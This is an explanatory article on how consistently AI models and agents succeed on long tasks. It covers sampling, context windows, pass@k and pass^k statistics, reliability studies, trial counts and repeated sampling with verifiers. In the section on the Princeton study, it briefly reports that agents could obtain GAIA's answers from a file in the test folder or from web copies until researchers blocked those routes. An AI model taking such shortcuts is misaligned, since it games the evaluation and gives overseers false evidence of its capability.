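# Peak performance and sustained reliability of large AI models over long tasks and contexts

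## Peak performance, reliability and context windows

Peak performance is the best result an artificial intelligence (AI) model reaches over many attempts at a task. Reliability is how consistently it succeeds on repeated attempts at the same task or similar ones. The two can differ widely in the large language models of 2026. The strongest models sometimes do better than any human expert, and at other times make mistakes a competent person would not. The gap matters most in long tasks, such as a software project of several days or a question about a thousand pages of documents, because they offer more chances to go wrong.

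### How a model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand rounds. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, usually called thinking, in the same way before they answer.

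Picking the next token, which is called sampling, normally involves chance. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives Canberra a probability of 92%, Sydney 5% and Melbourne 3%. (These numbers are invented, and a real model spreads its probabilities over many thousands of tokens.) Software that draws from these probabilities will write Sydney about once in twenty runs, even with the same model and prompt. On harder tasks the early draws can matter a great deal. One run may start a proof by induction and another a proof by contradiction, and perhaps only one approach works. So the same prompt can produce a correct proof in one run and a useless one in another.

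Developers can reduce the role of chance by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares them before rescaling, which in the example cuts Sydney from 5% to about 0.3%. As T approaches zero, the software always takes the most likely token.

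Even then, runs can differ. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and a model that works with live websites or shared files encounters different conditions each time. A low temperature also doesn't make the most likely token correct. If the model had given Sydney a 60% probability, it would name the wrong capital on practically every run at a temperature near zero.

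### What the context window holds

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that it can use at once. *Context windows*, a page in the AI company Anthropic's developer documentation, compares it to a working memory, separate from the much larger body of text used in training. The window has to hold the user's instructions, uploaded documents, the earlier conversation, tool descriptions and the answer in progress. It also has to hold the model's thinking, although Anthropic's software generally drops the thinking from earlier turns to save space.

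Several of Anthropic's 2026 models have context windows of a million tokens, but one of them, Claude Fable 5, can produce at most 128,000 tokens per request. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, a profile of an OpenAI model by a firm that tests AI systems, also lists a window of a million tokens, or about 1,500 A4 pages. These figures are limits on length, and researchers have to measure separately how accurately a model works when its window is nearly full.

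A model by itself keeps nothing from one call to the next. A chatbot can refer back to a remark from ten minutes ago because the software around it sent the earlier conversation along with the new message.

### From model to agent

That surrounding software also lets a model work for hours. The glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), from the AI model host Hugging Face, describes a bare model as one that answers one prompt and stops. An agent is a model that works in a loop, choosing actions, using tools and reading the results. The scaffold is the software that runs the loop and gives the model its tools, memory and instructions.

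When an agent has to fix a bug, for example, the scaffold sends the model the bug report, general instructions and a list of tools, such as one that opens a file and one that runs the tests. The model writes a request for one of these tools in a fixed format. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Once the file's contents are in its context, the model may request an edit, then a test run, then another edit. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the scaffold hits a limit on time or cost.

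Hugging Face reserves "harness" for the part that runs the loop and "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "agent harness" and "scaffold" interchangeably. The broad sense, which covers all these parts, is more useful for discussing reliability because users get the results of the whole system. Two products built on the same model can behave very differently, and an agent's test score measures the model and scaffold together.

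The score also depends on what the testers count as success. Anthropic separates the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the world when the attempt ends. A flight-booking agent may finish by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

### Long tasks and long contexts

A long task is different from a long context, though people often treat them as one. If a lawyer loads a million tokens of correspondence into a model and asks when the buyer first complained about a defect, the context is very long but the task is short, because the model only has to find one passage or combine a few.

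A project can also run much longer than any single context would allow. Anthropic describes coding projects in which one agent broke a product specification into a list of tasks. A second agent then built the features one at a time, and at the end of each session it left files that the next session could use to continue the work. A later version, with separate agents to plan, build and evaluate, ran for several hours without human help. The scaffold can also extend a project through compaction, which replaces a long working history with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue.

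Long contexts and long tasks tend to produce different failures. The typical risk in a long context is that the model overlooks a relevant passage or confuses two similar ones. In a long task, the typical risk is that an early mistake goes unnoticed and hours of later work depend on it. A larger context window does little to prevent that, and better planning won't help the model find a passage it overlooked.

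In an ordinary agent run, however, the context grows with the number of steps, because every tool result goes into it. If each step adds 5,000 tokens, a million-token window is full after 200 steps. If the agent starts making mistakes at step 150, we can't tell from that run alone whether the amount of text or the number of steps caused them. To find out, researchers have to hold one fixed while they vary the other.

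### Best attempt, success rate and length

Suppose a model tries the same hard programming task 20 times and succeeds 3 times. The model can do the task, but it failed 17 times. People who argue about what AI can do are often each relying on a different one of these facts.

Whether peak performance or reliability matters more depends largely on whether there is a way to recognise a good attempt. Where a proof checker or a thorough set of tests can identify the success, three successes in twenty attempts may be enough, though all twenty may have to be run. A customer service agent usually gets one try per customer, so its success rate on a single try determines how many customers it helps. Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds and pass^k for the chance that all k do.

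Models with the same average success rate can also differ in how their failures are distributed across tasks. One model that scores 70% might always solve seven tasks out of ten and never solve the other three, while another might solve each of the ten tasks 70% of the time. Users can learn which tasks not to give the first model. They have to check all of the second model's work, though a second try will often help.

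A model's best result and success rate can both change as the task or the input grows. A model that fixes a bug in a small program nine times in ten may succeed far less often when the same bug is in a huge program, or when the fix is one step in a week's work. To measure the effect of task length, researchers use the time horizon, which is the task length at which they predict an agent will succeed at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%. They measure task length by the time a human expert would need.

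### What "above human" can mean

Whether a model is better than humans at a task can depend on whether it is compared with the median worker in the job, an expert, the best expert alive, or a team whose members check each other's work.

Invented error rates for tax returns illustrate why the choice of human comparison matters. Suppose the median preparer makes a serious error in 6% of returns, a typical expert in 3% and the best expert in 1%. If a firm employs median preparers and a reviewer catches four out of five of their errors, only 1.2% of its returns go out with a serious error, even though none of its staff is exceptional. A model with a 2% error rate is then more reliable than the median preparer and the typical expert, but less reliable than the best expert and the firm. For anyone who would otherwise hire the firm, the relevant comparison is between the model and the firm.

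Models' work can also be checked. It is fair to compare a single attempt by a model to one by a person working alone, or a model whose output is reviewed by a second model to a team. Comparing a model's best of twenty attempts to an expert's single attempt favors the model, while comparing its unreviewed first draft to published, edited human work favors the humans. People also have bad days, and their first drafts also contain errors.

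"The best expert" is also an inconsistent standard, because in research it often means whoever in the world is strongest on a particular problem, and that person changes with the problem. A model could fall slightly short of this standard in every field and still have a wider range than any human.

### Uneven capability across fields

The answer also depends on the field, because no model is equally good at everything. The research group Epoch AI makes some of this visible with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number per model. The index rests on a simple curve:

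expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the group scores a model in a single field by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope unchanged and re-estimating the model's capability from that field's benchmarks alone. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. The mathematics score means that its results in that field are what would be expected of a model with an overall score of 170. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1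 has a lower overall score, 164, but a higher one in software engineering, 167, so which model is better depends on the work.

The six-point gap between Astra's two fields is a little under a third of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so the unevenness is real but moderate. Some of it may be noise, since Epoch AI computes a field's score from as few as two benchmarks. Which field is stronger seems to vary by developer. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for Anthropic's models, and finds that the strength in software appears in most generations while the weakness in mathematics may be shrinking.

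The index compares models with other models, so its scores don't show whether a model is above or below people. Difficulty here means difficulty for AI, and a task that is hard for most models may be easy for a person. Astra's scores of 170 in mathematics and 164 in software therefore don't show whether it is further ahead of mathematicians than of programmers. A field's average also can't show whether a model that solves a hard problem today will solve it again tomorrow, or fail on a similar but easier one.

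The question is whether current models can outperform skilled people on every attempt, even as tasks and inputs get longer. Where they cannot, the question is what would make them succeed reliably instead of occasionally.

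## Measuring one success in many attempts against success every time

To find out whether a model succeeds on every attempt, researchers have to run it on the same task several times and count the successes. They can estimate both pass@k and pass^k from these counts.

### Calculating pass@k and pass^k

Suppose researchers run a model n times on one task and it succeeds c times. Their estimate of pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is c/n. For k attempts, the estimates are:

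pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. Both formulas assume that k of the n recorded runs are picked at random. Of the C(n, k) possible picks, C(n − c, k) contain only failures, so the first formula gives the chance of picking at least one success. C(c, k) of the picks contain only successes, so the second gives the chance that every picked run succeeded. For a whole benchmark, researchers apply the formulas to each task and average the results.

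A model that succeeds 3 times in 20 has a pass@1 of 15%. Its pass@5 is 1 − 6,188/15,504, or about 60%, while its pass^2 is 3/190, or about 1.6%.

Estimating pass^k as (c/n)^k, without the combinations, gives values that are too high on average. Suppose a model solves a task half the time, so its true pass^2 is 25%. In two runs, it has a 25% chance of no successes, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. The simpler estimate is 0%, 25% or 100% in these cases, which averages 37.5% when weighted by their probabilities. The formula above gives 0%, 0% or 100%, for a weighted average of 25%.

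The arithmetic is simpler when researchers run each task exactly k times. Then pass@k is the share of tasks the model solved at least once, and pass^k is the share it solved every time. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses this version on one of its benchmarks, with three trials per task, and counts unfinished trials as failures. As k grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises, so a pass^3 score from one study isn't comparable to a pass^8 score from another.

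### Variation within and between tasks

Two hypothetical models both average 50% on a benchmark. Model A succeeds half the time on every task. Its chance of failing eight times in a row is 1 in 256, and so is its chance of succeeding eight times in a row, so its pass@8 is 99.6% and its pass^8 is 0.4%. Model B always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, so its pass@8 and pass^8 are both 50%. A single run per task would give the two models about the same score.

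METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results from a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports how OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. These lengths are close to the model's 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which METR estimates from a curve fitted to results on tasks of many lengths. GPT-5 solved about a third of these tasks every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

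If we assume for illustration that each task in the mixed group has a 50% success rate, the three cases compare as follows.

| Pattern of success | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: 50% on every task | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Model B: always solves half, never the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One third always, one third never, one third at 50% | 50% | 67% | 33% |

Statisticians would describe the difference by splitting the variance of the results into two parts. If p is the success rate on a task and m is the average of p over all tasks, then:

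m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p between tasks

The first term on the right is the variation from run to run on the same task, and the second is from task to task. When the average success rate is 50%, the total variance is always 0.25. All of it lies within tasks for Model A and between tasks for Model B. In the case modelled on GPT-5, about two thirds lies between tasks. So most of the uncertainty about whether such a model will succeed comes from which task it gets, and running it again often won't help.

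METR normally runs each task six times, so "always" usually means six successes in six runs. A model with a 90% success rate on a task will succeed in all six runs about 53% of the time. GPT-5 would therefore probably fail some of the tasks it "always" solved if it were run on them more times.

### τ-bench and its successor

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k together with τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from customers of a shop or an airline. A language model plays the customer. The agent uses tools to look up and change records, and must follow written company rules. At the end of the conversation, software compares the database with the state a correct solution would have left.

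In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then one of the best models, succeeded on 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was under 25%, meaning it failed at least once in eight tries on more than three quarters of the tasks. The result also shows that GPT-4o could do some of the tasks dependably, although people often cite the drop as proof that agents are erratic. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%, much lower than the actual figure.

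*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) left out 24 of the original test's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. A wrong answer key can make a model that is right every time appear to fail every time, and repeating the run won't expose the mistake.

Researchers were still using a successor, τ²-bench, in October 2026. In March 2026, Steel.dev's *tau bench*, a registry of published results, listed 70.2% for an Anthropic model and 69.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. These figures come from different developers and test set-ups, and some include a third type of customer service, telecoms. They can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 61%, and they don't show how often the newer models succeed eight times in a row.

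### The Princeton study

pass^k counts only whether the agent succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, argue that reliability involves more than that. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people, they divide it into four dimensions, which they measure with twelve metrics.

Consistency is whether the agent gets the same outcome on repeated runs, takes similar steps to reach it and uses similar amounts of time and money. Robustness is how much of its accuracy the agent keeps when researchers reword the instructions, make its tools fail or change the format of its data. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety, in the narrow sense used here, is how often the agent breaks rules such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm results.

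The measure of consistent outcomes is close to pass^k in spirit but treats failure differently. For a task with an observed success rate of p, it is:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1 for outcome consistency, while four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the result is the same every time. The researchers intended this, as they wanted measures that don't rise automatically with accuracy. The least accurate agent in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* succeeds 16.7% of the time but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than most of the more accurate agents.

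The final version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo in early 2024 to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. The researchers gave them the 26 airline tasks without known errors and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. They ran each task five times with the same instructions, then tested the models with five rewordings of each task, with a 20% rate of tool faults, and with format changes such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

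Accuracy across the 15 agents ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. That score averages consistency (whether an agent does its work the same way twice), predictability (how well it judges its own work) and robustness, with safety kept separate. The agent with the highest reliability score beats the least accurate one mostly on predictability, by 0.41, compared with 0.10 on consistency and 0.02 on robustness.

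Recent models are better calibrated, so when they express 80% confidence, they are right closer to 80% of the time. But they are not consistently better at discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to tasks they got right than to tasks they got wrong. The most accurate agent scores 0.54 on discrimination, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Users might be able to estimate from its confidence roughly how many of its answers are wrong, but they would get almost no help in finding which ones.

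How fast reliability has risen depends on the benchmark. The software company causaLens reports in *What makes AI Agents Reliable?* that in the February 2026 preprint, accuracy on GAIA rose by 0.21 a year and reliability by 0.03, one seventh as fast. On τ-bench, reliability rose about half as fast as accuracy. Kahn (2026), in the Fortune newsletter *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, gives the same two ratios but swaps the benchmarks, which doesn't fit the paper's finding that reliability on GAIA barely improved. In the paper's final version, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were also more accurate on GAIA than their predecessors but no more reliable.

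The preprint also contained an error in the formula for outcome consistency, which gave a score of zero to every task on which the five runs didn't all agree. The researchers have since corrected it. The old scores therefore show the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported scores from 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint. So even the most consistent models at the time had mixed results on about a quarter of tasks, and the least consistent on about 70%.

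The researchers got these mixed results even though they set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. They think this setting may have led them to overstate reliability, since an agent may need a higher temperature to reach its best accuracy. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to attempt a task. Agents generally handled broken tools well, but some lost accuracy when the researchers merely reworded a request. The most reliable agent overall kept 84% of its accuracy after rewording.

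The study used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and relied on a language model to judge safety violations. The researchers also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file in the test folder or from copies on the web, and they blocked these routes for the final version.

A deeper objection is that reliability might stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, since an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this in principle, but they think unsupervised, high-stakes work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. They note that a straight-line extension of the reliability trend would reach 100% in about three years, but they reject this forecast because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

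The outcome consistency index also leaves out accuracy by design, so it can stay flat while the number of tasks that an agent completes every time goes up. An agent that always solves eight tasks out of ten is far more useful than one that always solves five, and its pass^k is 80% instead of 50%, but both have perfect outcome consistency. The index's slow rise is therefore good evidence that agents remain unpredictable on the tasks they haven't mastered, but weaker evidence about how many they have mastered.

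### Repeated runs on longer tasks

GAIA and τ-bench consist mostly of short tasks. For *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) wrote 396 tasks of four lengths, from under five minutes of human work to over two hours, divided equally among software engineering, web research and document processing. They ran ten open-weight models three times on each task with each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 usable runs. The single-attempt success rates with the simpler scaffold include the following:

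| Model | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 96.0% | 78.8% | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 9.1% | 2.0% | 8.1% |
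| Average of all ten | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |

Every model did worse on the longest tasks than on the shortest, but by very different amounts. GLM-4.5 Air had the best score on short tasks and fell to fourth on the longest. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B were almost level on short tasks, yet 20 points apart on the longest. A buyer who chose between these models using short tests could easily pick the wrong one for long tasks.

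The type of work mattered as much as the length. On a scale with partial credit, the average score for software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. One reason is that the time a task takes a person is a poor predictor of how many steps an agent needs. Some documents that take a person 45 to 60 minutes to process require only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task that takes a person as long requires 15 to 25.

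Despite the paper's title, these results by length are pass@1 figures, which only set bounds on pass^3. For MiniMax M2.5 on the longest tasks, pass^3 could be as low as 57% if its chance of success were the same on every task, or as high as 83% if it always solved the same tasks and failed the rest.

Khanal and colleagues also compare the variance of results on longer and shorter tasks. For the top four models it is about two and a half times as high on the longer ones, and for the weakest models it is lower. They treat a high ratio as a sign of capability and advise choosing models that combine it with a high success rate on long tasks. But when each result is either a success or a failure, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and it is largest when p is 50%. GLM-4.5 Air's success rate fell from 90.7% on the two shorter groups of tasks to 72.7% on the two longer ones. That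 fall alone would produce a ratio of 2.35, close to the measured 2.37. A model that stayed at 95% throughout would have a ratio of 1, so the advice would count against the most dependable model.

The study didn't include any of the leading closed models, which the researchers expect to be more reliable. They also stopped runs at 120,000 tokens of total input. Long tasks are more likely to reach this limit, so it may explain part of the decline. Other runs broke down into disorganised tool use, a problem discussed in the later section on models' own earlier output.

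### Results from newer models

Toloka, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers, published pass^5 figures for 18 models on routine business tasks in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 52%. Several other GPT and Claude models scored in the high 40s, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 36% and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best open-weight model, at 33%. Most of the others scored below 20%.

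GPT-5.5's score rises only to about 60% under the most generous scoring of the same work. So it failed most of its attempts at the tasks it didn't solve all five times. This resembles Model B more than Model A, and suggests that extra attempts would help the agent less than the knowledge or instructions it lacked. Toloka has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the scores do support it.

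GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's best model, but Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark of 122 long professional tasks from 55 sub-industries, includes models from late 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fully passed 45.9% of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%. Gemini 4 Carbon's average score, which gives partial credit, was 77.4%. The newest models can evidently do a large part of most of these tasks but complete fewer than half of them correctly.

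These results don't measure how consistent the models are. Each pass rate corresponds to a whole number of the 122 tasks, as it would if each model had attempted each task once. Claude Opus 5.5 might solve the same 53 tasks every time or a different set on each run. With so few tasks, the 95% margin of error is also about nine percentage points either way, and the three models are only four tasks apart.

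### How many trials a reliability claim needs

Researchers usually run each task three to eight times. Those runs are enough to show that a model is unreliable, because one failure proves it can fail, but far too few to show that it is reliable.

Suppose a model has a true failure rate of f and its trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − f)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, statisticians look for the value of f at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

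(1 − f)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, f, is about 3/n. The approximation is poor when there are only a few trials, so the table gives exact values.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 100 | 3% |
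| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

An agent that succeeds five times out of five on a task could still fail at it almost half the time. To show that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 trials without a single failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total, and if two fail, about 6,300. Showing the 99.9% to 99.999% success rates that the Princeton researchers consider necessary for high-stakes work would take between 3,000 and 300,000 trials without a failure.

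An agent that only just meets the standard, with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance is still only about 74%.

This much testing is affordable for short tasks. Khanal and colleagues put their costs at less than a cent per run, so 3,000 runs would cost around $15. Testing long professional tasks this much would take far longer. Gemini 4 Carbon ran for about 157 hours on the 122 tasks in Snorkel AI's benchmark. At that pace, 3,000 trials would take about 3,900 hours, although many agents could work in parallel.

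The trials must also be independent, which repeated runs of the same few tasks are not when the goal is to measure reliability across a whole type of work. Suppose an agent handles 98% of airline requests perfectly and always fails on the other 2%. A random set of 26 requests has a 59% chance of containing none of the ones it fails on. In that case, testers could run all 26 a thousand times each and never see an error. To show that an agent is reliable across a type of work, testers need many different tasks, in roughly the proportions users will bring them.

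The same problem affects margins of error. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* addresses this by resampling whole tasks. The researchers draw a random set of tasks 10,000 times, allowing repeats within each set, and recalculate the result each time from all the trials of the tasks drawn. The spread of these results then reflects the number of different tasks as well as the number of runs.

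Faulty tasks also limit how high a success rate a benchmark can measure. If 1% of its tasks have wrong answer keys, a perfect agent will score 99%, and no amount of testing on that benchmark can support a claim of 99.9%. METR cites this sensitivity to broken tasks as one reason it doesn't publish time horizons for a 99% success rate. To do so, METR would also need many more tasks, most of them very short, and reliable measurements of how long people take to do them.

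A bound on how often an agent fails also does not measure how severe the failures are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, points out that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. It therefore adds two dimensions to the Princeton list for agents that act on the outside world or keep a memory: whether people can recover from a failure, and whether they can keep control of the agent. Three thousand trials without an error would support the claim that an agent rarely makes a mistake when it issues refunds, but they would not show what it does after making one.

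## How rare successes become solved problems

A model that rarely gets a problem right can still solve it if it makes many attempts and a good check picks out a correct one. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. With 300 attempts, it is about 95%. But picking one of the attempts at random still gives only a 1% chance of a correct answer. Raising that to 63% with 100 attempts requires a verifier, meaning any check that separates right results from wrong ones.

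### How strict the check has to be

Few verifiers are perfect. Suppose one passes every correct attempt but also a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the model's success rate is p. The chance that an attempt which passed is really correct is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

| Success rate per attempt | Check passes 10% of wrong attempts | Check passes 1% | Check passes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
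| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

The rarer the successes, the stricter the check has to be. A referee who misses one flawed proof in a hundred is good enough for a model that is right half the time. If the model is right once in a thousand attempts, ten out of every eleven proofs this referee accepts will be wrong. More attempts don't help, because the number of wrong proofs accepted grows as fast as the number of right ones.

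First Proof, a challenge that set ten research-level mathematics problems in early 2026, showed how convincing wrong proofs can be. According to The Sociable, AI systems including GPT-5.2 Pro confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) covers a stronger internal model's attempts at the same problems. The company thought at least five of these attempts were probably correct. It had also believed another was correct but later judged it wrong.

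Mathematicians can avoid most of this risk with Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The main remaining risk is that the theorem written in Lean differs from the one people wanted proved, so someone still has to read the statement, which can be quick. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that the formal statement for one 199-page proof by an OpenAI model is nine lines long.

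### Early measurements of repeated sampling

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how a benchmark's pass@k, which they call coverage, changes with repeated attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from open-source software projects, the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. At the time, the best system limited to one attempt solved 43%. The researchers used the benchmark's own tests to identify successes, but a programmer with a new bug often has no such tests.

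They also tested repeated sampling without a verifier. When they increased a small Llama 3 model's attempts at competition mathematics problems from 100 to 10,000, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when they chose a final answer by majority vote or a second model's scores, without knowing the solution, accuracy improved by less than one percentage point, to about 41%. For more than half the problems, these methods missed a correct answer that was among the samples. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), a Microsoft study, concludes that when repeated samples include a correct answer, stronger verification could still improve the results.

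Coverage often grew by a similar amount each time the number of attempts increased tenfold. Progress on a single problem is much faster, because the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the difference to the varying difficulty of the problems. A problem with a 10% success rate will almost certainly be solved within 50 attempts, while one with a 0.1% rate needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance. As the easier problems are solved, the remaining ones need more and more attempts.

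For some problems, no practical number of attempts is enough. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled 127 runs of various 2025 models on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with answers that software can check. The models solved 165 of 290 problems (57%) at least once. Most problems solved by one kind of model were also solved by another, so switching models would have added little.

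### The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs

In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. OpenAI's system proved that such a flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time.

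OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the search in unusual detail. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at the same time. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message each other. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, having sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

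OpenAI doesn't give the cost in dollars. At Astra's list price of $50 per million output tokens, 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million, but OpenAI used a more capable internal model with no public price. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) also puts the computing cost in the millions.

OpenAI's staff steered the search throughout. They gave some groups of agents versions of the problem that would lead to a proof of smoothness and gave others versions that would lead to a disproof. When nearly 100 agents unexpectedly solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They also used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. Partway through, they switched to a newer version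 of the model.

The 10,000 agents can't be counted as 10,000 independent attempts because they built on each other's work. OpenAI also doesn't report how many other groups worked on the problem without success. The result shows what the whole operation could do in four days with a few experts choosing its direction, but it gives almost no information about how one agent would do alone.

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread, and states that all the zeros still in question lie on a single line. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a new partial result. In October, OpenAI released a proof that the zeta function has no zeros in the outer quarter of the strip where they might have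 been.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language. Within a day, independent mathematicians had used several proof checkers to confirm that every step is valid. They could do this before anyone understood the argument, which is so long and rough that mathematicians expect to spend months studying it.

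Alpöge had a large part in the work that Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credits to AI in its headline. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he says that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A collaboration like this can't show a model's success rate, because Alpöge's choices shaped what Claude attempted next.

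### GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect scores

Benchmark scores come closer to measuring a typical attempt because they also count the problems the model fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. If the FrontierMath score reflects one attempt per problem, Astra fails only 2.4% of attempts on average, so luck can't explain much of the score.

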